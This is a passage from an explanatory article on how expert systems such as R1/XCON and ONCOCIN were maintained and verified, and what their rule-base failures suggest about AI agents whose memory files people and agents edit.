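# Expert system maintenance failures and what they suggest about AI agents with editable memories

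## What are an expert system's knowledge base and an agent's editable memory?

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice or makes specialist decisions by applying a store of explicit knowledge. Most of that knowledge is if-then rules that people wrote after questioning human experts. Expert systems boomed in the 1980s. An agent, in the current sense, is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to pursue a goal. Many agents now keep written records that carry over from one task to the next. In both cases, a person can read and change part of the system's knowledge. Many expert systems became hard to keep correct as their rules multiplied and the world around them changed. Whether agents' records will also become hard to keep correct depends a good deal on how each kind of system stores and applies its knowledge.

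### Expert systems

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, attribute the success of expert systems to keeping two components separate. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about one narrow subject, such as blood infections in the medical program MYCIN. The inference engine, or interpreter, applies those rules to the case at hand. People can therefore "tell" the system something new by adding a statement to the knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule that forecast rain calls for an umbrella. Once someone adds the fact that rain is forecast for today, the system will answer yes when asked whether an umbrella is needed.

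A well-documented example is R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital, which later renamed the program XCON, gave customers unusual freedom to choose their machines' components. R1 took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing components, and drew diagrams showing where each one should go. According to McDermott's paper *R1* (1980), the program then had 772 rules, which stated how components could or must fit together. A separate database listed about eight properties for each of the 420 available components, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support.

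The rules stay the same while the program runs. What changes is working memory, which starts out empty and fills with descriptions of the current case: the components on the order, the layout so far, the subtask in progress. The interpreter connects the two by repeating a short cycle:

1. Match: compare the conditions of the rules with the contents of working memory, and find every rule whose conditions all hold.
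2. Select: pick one of those rules. The procedure for picking has the name conflict resolution.
3. Act: carry out the chosen rule's action, which usually changes working memory.

Since working memory has changed, different rules may qualify on the next cycle. The interpreter stops when no rule qualifies or when an action halts it.

A toy version with three rules, simplified from constraints that McDermott describes, illustrates the cycle. A tape drive then called a "master" could serve at most seven "slave" drives, and disk drives had to connect to a massbus, a channel that linked them to the rest of the machine.

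- Tape rule: if the subtask is checking the order, and there are more than seven slave drives for each master, then convert one slave drive into a master.
- Finishing rule: if the subtask is checking the order, then end that subtask and begin assigning drives.
- Disk rule: if the subtask is assigning drives, and a disk drive has no massbus, and some massbus has room, then assign the disk drive to that massbus.

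When a customer orders one master tape drive, eight slave drives, one disk drive and one massbus, working memory holds a list of those components and a note that the current subtask is checking the order.

In the first cycle, the tape rule qualifies because eight slave drives are too many for one master. The finishing rule also qualifies, because it requires only that the check be under way. When one rule matched everything in working memory that another matched, plus something more, OPS4, the programming language of R1, ran the more specialised rule first. The interpreter therefore runs the tape rule, and working memory now records two masters and seven slaves.

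In the second cycle, the tape rule no longer qualifies because the order already has enough masters. The disk rule doesn't qualify either, because the subtask is still checking the order. Only the finishing rule qualifies, and it changes the subtask to assigning drives. A third cycle would assign the disk drive, after which no rule would qualify and the program would stop.

R1 worked the same way on a larger scale. One of its rules for assigning a disk drive had six conditions, including whether the program already knew which type of cable the drive needed. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years*, a 1981 history of the project, that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each step on average. The interpreter compares symbols without using judgement, so sensible results depend on somebody having written sensible rules. McDermott wrote them by showing R1's output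 to Digital's configuration experts, asking what was wrong with it, and turning their answers into new rules. A person who does this work is called a knowledge engineer.

### Agents with explicit memory

A language model's knowledge is instead spread across its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so no one can look up a line and correct it. Bădică and colleagues point out that such a model has no real equivalent of "telling". If a user says that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use that for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the old answer. Further training can change the weights, but it is expensive.

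Besides its weights, a model can draw on the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. This includes instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. This text does not last. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning they retain nothing from one call to the next.

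Explicit memory fills this gap with readable records outside the weights, such as text files or database entries, which an agent or a person can add, change or delete. An entry affects the model only when something copies it into the context window. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) calls this token-level memory and distinguishes it from memory in the weights and from "latent" memory in the model's internal numerical states. Of the three, only token-level memory, which people can read, resembles a knowledge base.

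A memory entry is written, retrieved, used and revised. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests and they fail because they need a local copy of the database program Redis. The agent adds a line to a file saying that the tests need Redis. A week later, a new session starts with a fresh context window, and the software around the model retrieves the line by copying it into that window. The model uses the line by starting Redis before it runs the tests. If the project later moves to a different database, the programmer or the agent has to revise the line.

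Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, puts the same loop into two formulas:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the model, π, chooses an action a on the basis of the new input x, its goals g, and whatever the retrieval function R fetches from the memory M. The update function U then produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. In a well-designed system, according to Du, U does more than append new entries. It also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. The two formulas feed each other, since the agent's actions determine what it writes down and its notes influence its later actions. R1 had no such loop: people changed its rules between runs. (Some rule-based research systems did have one. Soar, for instance, could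 write new rules into its own memory.)

The simplest way to retrieve an agent's memories is to load a whole file at the start of every session. When there are too many entries for that, a common method is to convert each entry and the current request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetch the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town with 25 characters, scored each memory for recency and importance as well as relevance. In other agents, the model chooses what to retrieve, using a tool that searches its own notes. In a few systems, the model is trained to decide when to store, fetch and discard entries.

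### Kinds of memory entry

Researchers usually sort memories with terms from psychology: semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for events, and procedural memory for how to do things. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) classes production rules, the kind R1 used, as procedural. A somewhat finer division is more useful for a comparison with rule bases because it separates entries people write from entries agents write.

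- A fact describes a user, a project or the world: "The API tests need a local Redis instance."
- An episode records one event, often with its time: "Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm."
- A lesson is a general rule of conduct that an agent writes down after one or more tasks: "If an item arrived damaged within the past seven days, offer express replacement."
- An instruction file holds standing orders, mostly from people: "Run the tests before committing a change."
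- A procedure, or skill, sets out how to do a certain kind of task: "To fill in a PDF form, follow these steps."

An agent can derive one kind of entry from another. The episode above comes from Generative Agents. Du sketches how a customer-service agent might learn something like the replacement lesson after handling hundreds of returns. In another of Du's examples, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses the three episodes into one fact, that this user puts the day before the month. Rewriting memories to make them shorter or more general is called consolidation.

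Under Agent Skills, an open standard, each skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and short description, and it reads the full instructions when a task fits the description. The description works like the conditions of an expert system's rule, except that the model judges whether the task fits. *Skills overview*, published by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, lists skills from Anthropic, partner firms, an organisation's administrators and individual users.

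### Memory systems in use in 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes in a separate folder called auto memory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins by loading the project's main instruction files in full, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to Claude's notes, whichever limit comes first. Claude opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. Users can edit or delete all of these files, which are plain text. Anthropic describes their contents as context rather than enforced configuration, so Claude tries to follow the instructions, but strict compliance isn't guaranteed. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the surrounding software runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

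OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaves less of the writing to the user. If the user turns on its memory feature, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, extracts what seems useful, and supplies it to later sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* lists preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls as typical contents. Users can inspect the memory files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand editing as the main way to control them. It also advises teams to keep required guidance in an instruction file, AGENTS.md, or in the project's documentation.

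ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved items, to which it mostly added when a user asked it to remember something. It now relies on a background process that composes memories from past conversations. In *Dreaming* (June 2026), OpenAI announced a new version that also revises entries as time passes, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later describes a past one. Users see a summary of these memories, which they can correct.

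Developers who build their own agents can get similar features. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of up to 2,000 text documents, which an agent reads and writes with ordinary file tools. Each change creates a permanent version, and a developer can make a store read-only. Other developers build the memory entirely from text files. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a wiki about conference speakers, sessions and trends. The agent may read the source documents but not change them, and an instruction file sets out how it should merge, update and retire pages.

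### Matching the parts

Sumers and colleagues offer a way to compare the two kinds of system. In its original form, a production rule allows one string of symbols to replace another. A language model also extends or modifies strings, but it does so probabilistically. Given a text X, it assigns a probability P(Y | X) to each possible continuation Y, and one of them becomes the output. On this view, a memory entry in the context window is part of X. It makes some continuations more likely, perhaps much more likely, but doesn't trigger any of them the way a satisfied rule triggers its action.

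A large difference between the two is that an agent with an empty memory still has everything the model learnt in training, and its memory entries add to that knowledge or override it. R1's permanent knowledge of how to configure a computer was in its rules and database, and without them the interpreter would have had nothing to apply.

| | Expert system such as R1 | Agent with explicit memory |
|---|---|---|
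| Lasting records | Rules and a database of components | Facts, episodes, lessons, instruction files, skills |
| Material for the current task | Working memory | Context window |
| What applies the records | Interpreter | Language model, which also draws on its weights |
| Who writes the records | Knowledge engineers, after talks with experts | Users, organisations and the agent itself |
| How the system selects them | It tests the rules' conditions on each cycle and picks one rule | It loads whole files, searches for similar entries or lets the model choose; many entries can be in play at once |
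| How the system applies them | Mechanically: the chosen rule's action follows | By interpretation: the model reads the text and works out what it calls for |

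## What did it take to keep expert systems up to date?

Digital Equipment Corporation began using R1 regularly in January 1980, and its staff had to keep changing the program for years afterwards. By 1987 R1, by then called XCON, had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Digital paid for a permanent group to make those changes, and XCON kept producing good configurations, but it became steadily harder to change. It is less certain how far other expert systems followed the same course, because few were as large and many didn't last as long.

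### R1's first two years

The version that McDermott demonstrated to Digital in April 1979 had about 250 rules and had taken about three person-months to write. It could configure simple orders, but it made mistakes on harder ones, from which McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, because special cases had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

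Digital then ran R1 on its 50 most recently booked orders and asked six experts to check the output. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than Digital's human configurers normally worked out. Digital decided to use R1 regularly, and people there expected it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

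The first year went worse than that. Between May and December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports by cause, and five causes came up about equally often:

- a wrong description in the component database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as someone had typed it in
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report

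Roughly three in five reports therefore concerned a real fault in the rules or the database, which means such faults affected about a quarter of all orders. The test had shown a similar rate, with 12 mistakes in 50 orders, so the problem was arguably foreseeable, although orders also became more complex in 1980. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

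By then, McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had already rewritten R1's rule base once. In the first half of 1980, they moved R1 to OPS5, a newer version of its programming language. They could have translated the old rules in a few weeks, but they spent four person-months on a rewrite because months of piecemeal additions had left many redundant rules, including groups that a single general rule could replace. The new version could do more with about 500 rules than the old one could with 750. About 100 of the discarded rules had only checked whether a subtask was complete, and features of OPS5 made another 50 unnecessary. The team eliminated about 150 more by removing duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the program's methods, and added about 50 new rules.

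McDermott was surprised by how long the rewrite took and how much smaller the result was. He concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, since experts recall many exceptions only when they see the program mishandle them. But a knowledge base that grows this way tends to become convoluted and hard for its maintainers to understand. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

The rule base immediately grew again, from about 500 rules in June 1980 to about 850 in December. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed. The other 250 gave R1 new abilities. R1 always added the missing components to an incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July a plant manager complained that this made R1 less useful. About a fifth of the orders that plants received were incomplete. A plant would assemble what it could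 and ask the customer about the rest, so it needed a diagram of the partial machine, but R1 drew only the complete one. About 50 new rules made R1 configure such orders twice, the second time leaving out any component that depended on a missing one. Another 100 or so handled special requirements from customers who were buying many near-identical machines. McDermott hadn't planned for either of these additions. The last 100 or so worked out where to put the cabinets in a room. McDermott had known about this gap but left it until Digital began planning to use R1 in sales offices, where staff could supply details of the customer's site.

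These 250 rules dealt with situations that earlier versions of R1 had left out, rather than correcting mistakes about which components fit together. The earlier versions had assumed that a plant would want a diagram of the complete machine, that a customer would use the machine in a typical way, and that the cabinets could stand in a straight line in an indefinitely long room. McDermott reports that the two unplanned additions required almost no change to existing rules, so R1 was still easy to extend at 850 rules.

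### Growth after 1980

Published counts of the rules don't fully agree. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, which began as a 1983 conference talk by a Digital employee, gives about 750 rules when Digital received the program in 1980. McDermott dates that number to September 1979 and gives 500 for the middle of 1980, so Polit may have meant the version before the rewrite. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a secondary account, takes its figures for 1982 and 1983 from a retrospective that Judith Bachant of Digital wrote with McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200 after seven years of growth. The highest figure, 10,129, appears in the University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, course notes that draw on a 1989 article about Digital's expert systems.

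| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | After the rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own group takes over | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | More computer models | KubeDojo |
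| About 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 orders built in the US | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All Digital systems sold in volume | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | A successor in preparation | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | | University of Auckland |

The last increase, nearly 4,000 rules in little more than a year, is much larger than any before it. Digital was rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, at the time, so the 1987 and 1988 figures may not measure the same thing.

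Much of the growth came from R1 having to handle more products. It started with one computer model, the VAX-11/780, and within four years it covered nearly everything Digital sold. Its component database held 420 descriptions in 1979 and, according to KubeDojo, 5,500 by November 1983. That is a thirteenfold increase, while the number of rules rose about fourfold. Every component needs its own description, even when one rule can apply to its whole class.

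XCON's maintainers changed more existing rules than they added. Soloway and colleagues report that about 50% of XCON's rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is 3,100 changed rules a year, or about 12 every working day. Between the end of 1980 and 1987, XCON gained a little over 800 rules a year on average, so even if the 3,100 includes all the new rules, more than 2,000 existing rules must have changed in a typical year. Some of these changes will have been improvements rather than corrections. Still, if Digital had left XCON alone for a year, a large share of its rules could have been out of date.

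A single change could take some thought, because the rules were long. One rule in the University of Auckland notes determines whether a certain type of disk drive can go at the top of a disk cabinet. It has 14 conditions and five actions. One condition excludes five named VAX models, and another excludes the H9643 cabinet. Whenever Digital brought out a new computer or cabinet, someone had to work out whether a rule like this should apply to it.

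The changes came largely from Digital's products, and storing the knowledge differently would not have prevented them. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a system that configured telephone equipment at AT&T. PROSE had relatively few rules and held most of its knowledge as descriptions of components and the values their properties could take. Digital had estimated that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast.

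Records other than expert systems also went out of date. AT&T's official product information was in its engineering drawings, which many employees could not read, so people had copied parts of it into paper ordering guides, spreadsheets and small computer programs. Those copies often fell behind the drawings. Any copy of a changing source can go out of date in this way, including an agent's notes on a software project, whatever their format.

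According to Wright and colleagues, the main difficulty was that the maintainers had no control over when changes came. A program that configures orders has to know about a new product by the time customers can buy it. Somebody also had to tell the maintainers about constraints they couldn't deduce from the equipment. Some came from the marketing department, and others existed to make a product cheaper to manufacture or simpler to order.

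### Who did the work

At first McDermott corrected the rules himself on monthly visits to Digital, while a Digital engineer corrected the component database. In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 to take over: a manager, five people for the rules, three for the component data and three to improve the flow of information between the program and the departments that used it. Of the five who worked on the rules, one knew a lot about AI and some had hardly programmed before. They took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5. By McDermott's account, they could then correct and extend the rules themselves.

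Polit describes a harder transition, in which Digital found that it could not simply take the university's program and keep it running. Most of the new group were Digital engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language in which McDermott had written the program. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON on their own. The two accounts are compatible if the engineers learned the language faster than they learned how to get knowledge from experts and fit it into a large existing program. The rules were explicit, and anyone who knew OPS5 could read them, but not every competent engineer could edit them safely.

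Digital had the same difficulty with its next expert system, XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components. The people who maintained XCON had no time for a second program, so Digital had to train others. It then set up a formal training programme that lasted about a year, with a 14-week introductory course taught by researchers from Digital and from universities, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. The programme aimed to train people to support Digital's expert systems, not to do research. Even so, trained staff were scarce, and groups within the company competed for them.

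Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, but he gave no figures to support this. He included both repairs and the work of adding what human experts had since learnt. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge eventually became too complex for one person to maintain, and the company divided XCON's rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise.

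The group also had to watch XCON's speed. At the end of 1979, an average order took about 2.5 minutes of computing time. By August 1980 it took about 15, because orders had become more complex, about a fifth of them now went through the program twice, and Digital had moved XCON to a slower computer. Digital wanted the time below two minutes, so the designer of OPS worked on a faster interpreter.

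### What Digital gained

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and puts the savings at about $25 million a year. Notes from the University of Auckland cite Digital's claim that the program saved about $40 million a year by avoiding configuration errors, against a development cost of many millions. The two figures may refer to different years. Both probably go back to Digital's own estimates, and Digital had some reason to estimate generously, since XCON had, as Polit remarks, given it a reputation as a leading practitioner of AI.

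The maintenance group's work nonetheless made XCON much more accurate. In 1980 the knowledge base was at fault in perhaps a quarter of orders. In 1986 XCON got only 2–5% of orders wrong, although it covered many more products and those products kept changing. That was still perhaps a few hundred orders a year.

Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but the program as increasingly difficult to change. Middlesex University likewise mentions expensive rewriting to keep the system working. Someone who looked only at XCON's output in 1987 could easily have missed the trouble its maintainers were having. An AI agent's good performance could similarly hide a memory that is becoming harder to correct.

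### How typical was XCON?

XCON was unusually large and well supported. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, call a program with a few thousand rules large for its time. They also cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of which were very small and built by one person.

Many expert systems never reached regular use. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a system that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed observing plans, and calls it one of very few rule-based systems to have become operational. The number soon rose, and *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, almost all in papers from 1986 or later. But companies seldom publish their failures, and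 as Nurminen and colleagues point out, most descriptions of expert systems concern prototypes or programs that had been in use only briefly. These descriptions contain little about upkeep.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and gathered detailed information on each. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were still thriving.

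Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the short lives of many of these systems. The most important factors appeared to be managerial:

- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it
- the move from development to maintenance went badly
- the organisation's priorities changed

Gill found many expert systems that still worked when their owners stopped using them. This is strong evidence against the common story that expert systems usually failed because their rules became too hard to maintain. If that were true, he should have found many that no longer did their job properly. Some systems would have disappeared even if they had been easy to edit, because users didn't want them or the company had moved on to something else.

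Two of Gill's four causes, however, are about maintenance. When a single developer builds a system and then leaves, the company loses the one person who understands the rules. Gill classifies this as a failure to retain staff, but it also results from how the knowledge is stored, since a rule base that any programmer could understand would still be maintainable after the developer left. Digital faced the same problem when it took over R1, but it had the money and Carnegie Mellon's help to get through it. Another reason not to read too much into the absence of technical collapse is that XCON's maintainers ran into serious difficulty only after years of growth, and a system that its owner abandons early never reaches that stage.

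The experience of Nurminen and colleagues suggests that technical difficulty mattered more. They helped build eight expert systems at the Nokia Research Center in the late 1980s and followed them for up to 15 years. One of these, RFT, was meant to help engineers design radio circuits, partly by applying rules its developers had collected from experienced designers. Writing a prototype was fairly easy, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem. Only RFT's graphical interface for drawing circuits survived.

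Only one of the eight, MATIAS, successfully used if-then rules in a deployed program. It assessed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. Most of its knowledge already existed in written policies and regulations, but expressing it took a few thousand rules, which were hard to check and maintain because there were so many. Nurminen and colleagues conclude that if-then rules are harder to maintain than most other ways of representing knowledge. They consider rules better suited to legal conditions, such as the terms of a loan, than to engineering, where much of the knowledge concerns objects and their relationships.

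Their evidence comes from one laboratory, and they were judging their own work. They also selected systems that had been successful, so the sample is weak evidence of how often expert systems failed. Even these systems were retired for different reasons. DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges and stored its knowledge in database tables, was used until about 1997, when Nokia's fixed-exchange business declined. CabCon, which designed cables, was only ever used to a limited extent because its rules could not produce enough of the designs that customers wanted, and users found its proposals awkward to correct by hand.

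These studies suggest that expert systems needed continuous, skilled maintenance, and that many organisations did not provide it for long. There is less evidence that rule bases usually became impossible to maintain. XCON shows that a determined owner could keep a very large one accurate for years.

### Decision-support rules in hospitals

Hospitals still depend on large numbers of explicit rules. Clinical decision-support software checks a patient's record and a doctor's orders against conditions written in advance. When the conditions are met, it displays an alert, for instance that a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal article on harm from faulty systems, describes the software's effects as generally positive, such as reducing medication errors and helping clinicians follow recommended practice.

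They also seem to go wrong quite often. The same article quotes a 2016 analysis by the medical informatics researcher Adam Wright and others, who found signs that malfunctions were widespread and probably much more frequent than earlier work had described. They judged hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback procedures inadequate to catch malfunctions before they reached users.

Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases from various healthcare organisations involving the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth, by injection or as eye drops. Some rules raised alerts wrongly, and others failed to raise alerts that were needed. The cause was often in the value sets, which are lists of items that a rule treats as equivalent. Some of these lists included routes by which a drug does not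 reach the rest of the body in a meaningful amount.

An invented example shows how one bad list can cause both kinds of error. Suppose a value set meant for drugs that circulate through the whole body also includes eye drops. A rule that warns against combining two drugs will then interrupt a doctor who prescribes one of them as eye drops, although there is little danger. Another rule might remind doctors to start a treatment unless the patient is already receiving it. If the patient is using the drug only as eye drops, the rule will wrongly count this as the treatment, and no reminder will appear. As with R1's component database, the fault is in the facts the rules rely on, and the rules themselves can be sensible.

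*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a broader range of causes. An alert can malfunction because its logic is inadequate, its medical content is wrong, its display is poorly designed, or it conflicts with another alert. New clinical recommendations, software releases, and changes in hospital policy or working practice can all cause these problems. Many hospitals go through similar changes, so similar malfunctions occur in different places. Alerts have also become more numerous and complex, and organisations now have to manage them as a collection.

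Digital would have recognised most of these causes, but it had a better chance of noticing the resulting errors. In R1's first year of use, a person checked its diagrams before technicians worked from them, and the plants had a form for reporting anything that looked wrong. Hospital staff can also see an unnecessary alert, although people who see too many tend to dismiss them without telling anyone. A missing alert is much harder to notice. The doctor sees an ordinary screen and has no reason to report a fault, so the rule can stay broken until someone audits it or a patient is harmed.

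## Why did large rule bases fail when they were edited or met unfamiliar cases?

A rule base can give wrong answers even when each of its rules is sensible. The rules use the same facts, and several can apply at once, so the effect of one rule depends on which others are present. Editors of a large rule base often couldn't predict the full effect of a change. An unedited rule base could also fail when it applied its rules to a case its developers had not foreseen.

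### Defects between rules

In the early 1980s, researchers at Stanford University were building ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at the university's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. Each trial had a written plan, which fixed the drugs, the doses and the circumstances in which a doctor should change them. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, define four defects that can arise between such rules. Some invented dosing rules illustrate them:

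- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results. One rule halves the dose if the patient's blood count is low, and another gives the full dose in the first cycle of treatment. A patient with a low count in the first cycle satisfies both.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result. One engineer writes a rule that halves the dose if the count is low and this is the first cycle. Another engineer later writes the same rule with the conditions in the opposite order.
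- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions. One rule halves the dose if the count is low, and another halves it if the count is low and the patient is over 70.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a conclusion, and no rule supplies one. One rule halves the dose for a low count in the first cycle, and another gives the full dose whenever the count is normal. Neither covers a low count in the second cycle.

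Rules can overlap through conflict, redundancy or subsumption, but only conflict is certain to be an error. Redundancy is harmless in a program that stops at the first rule to succeed, until someone corrects one copy and not the other. In a program like MYCIN, where each rule adds weight to a conclusion, a duplicate rule makes the same evidence count twice. Subsumption may be deliberate if the expert wants the special case to carry extra weight.

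*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) therefore treats such patterns as symptoms whose cause may lie elsewhere. In the subsumption example, whoever wrote the first rule may have forgotten a condition, such as that the patient has recently had radiation. If so, it would be a mistake to delete the rule about patients over 70 as superfluous.

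The Stanford team wrote a program that looked for all four defects before ONCOCIN was ready to run on a patient. Each rule named the quantity it set, such as a dose, and the drug and treatment to which it applied. The checker used this information in four steps:

1. Group the rules that set the same quantity in the same context.
2. List every condition that any rule in the group uses.
3. Draw up a table with one row for each combination of values those conditions can take, and enter the rules that apply.
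4. Mark the rows where rules conflict or overlap, and the rows that have no rule.

In their 1982 article *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, on which the chapter is based, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe report a check of seven rules that set the dose of the drug cytoxan. A knowledge engineer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had caused any errors.

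| Blood counts call for a lower dose? | Chemotherapy cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1 | 80 (default: 76) | |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 667, 67 | Redundant |
| No | 1 | Other | Default: 76 | |
| Yes | 1 | Other | None | Missing rule |
| No | Other | 1 | 82 (default: 76) | |
| Yes | Other | 1 | 600, 69 | Conflict |
| No | Other | Other | Default: 76 | |
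| Yes | Other | Other | None | Missing rule |

In the row with the conflict, rule 69 lowers the dose because of the patient's blood counts and rule 600 does not. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on which of the two it tried first. The two empty rows are a single gap, because no rule set a dose for patients whose blood counts called for a reduction unless they were in their first cycle after radiation. Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses, but they don't conflict, because the engineers had labelled rule 76 as a default for ONCOCIN to try only when the normal rules failed.

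While ONCOCIN was being built, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found arose because someone had entered the wrong context for a rule, which put the rule in the wrong table. The specialists and engineers also found the tables much easier to read than individual rules.

The checker could compare rules only with each other, so it reported nothing if two rules agreed on a dangerous dose. Its tables had columns only for conditions that some rule already used, so if nobody had thought of kidney function, the tables would not reveal the omission. It also reported a missing rule for any combination of values that no rule covered, even an impossible one such as a pregnant man, and an expert had to go through its findings and discard the impossible cases.

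Some contradictions involve rules from more than one table. Preece and colleagues give an example in which one rule classes anyone enrolled in a graduate course as a graduate student, and another classes anyone enrolled in an undergraduate course as an undergraduate. A student who takes one of each is classed as both. The rules set different properties, so a checker can detect the contradiction only if someone has declared that nobody can be both. Later tools covered more types of defect. For example, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program that also looked for rules that led back to themselves and conditions that could never hold.

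Checking every pair of rules by hand soon becomes hopeless as a rule base grows, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. R1 had about 250 rules when McDermott demonstrated it, which form 31,125 pairs. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about 25 times as many, and they formed about 19.2 million pairs, more than 600 times as many.

Most of those pairs contain unrelated rules, and grouping the rules removes these pairs from consideration. If 6,200 rules fell neatly into groups of ten, only 27,900 pairs would remain. ONCOCIN's rules were easy to group because each rule set one named quantity, whose value then stayed fixed. But R1's rules changed a shared working memory that determined which rules could run next, so two rules about quite different components could affect each other.

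### How a correct rule can disable another

When several rules qualify at once, conflict resolution determines which one runs. R1's interpreter selected the more specialised of two rules, as in the tape-drive example earlier. Other interpreters selected the rule that matched the newest items in working memory, or combined the two criteria. Selecting the more specialised rule lets an engineer write a general rule and add exceptions later without editing it. But it also makes a rule's effect depend on other rules, including ones its author never saw.

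An invented example shows the danger. Suppose that a program fills cabinets with disk drives, that each cabinet has room for five, and that a full cabinet needs a fan. Orders have never exceeded five drives, and the program contains this rule:

- Fan rule: if the current cabinet holds five drives, then add a fan to it.

The company begins to accept larger orders, and an engineer adds a second rule:

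- New-cabinet rule: if the current cabinet holds five drives, and another drive is waiting, then start a new cabinet and make it the current one.

Both rules describe the hardware correctly. On an order for five drives, only the fan rule qualifies, so the program adds the fan. On an order for six, both rules qualify once the fifth drive is in place. The new-cabinet rule matches everything that the fan rule matches, plus the waiting drive, so the interpreter runs the new-cabinet rule first. The current cabinet is now empty, so the fan rule no longer qualifies. The program puts the sixth drive in the second cabinet and finishes, leaving the customer with a full first cabinet that has no fan.

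A check for conflicting conclusions would probably miss this problem, because one rule concerns fans and the other concerns cabinets. Rerunning old orders would miss it too, since none of them had more than five drives. The engineer could prevent it by making the new rule fire only after the full cabinet has a fan, but only if they know the fan rule exists.

When a system prefers the newest items in working memory, an edit that only changes the order in which items are added can change which of two rules runs first, even if nobody has edited either rule.

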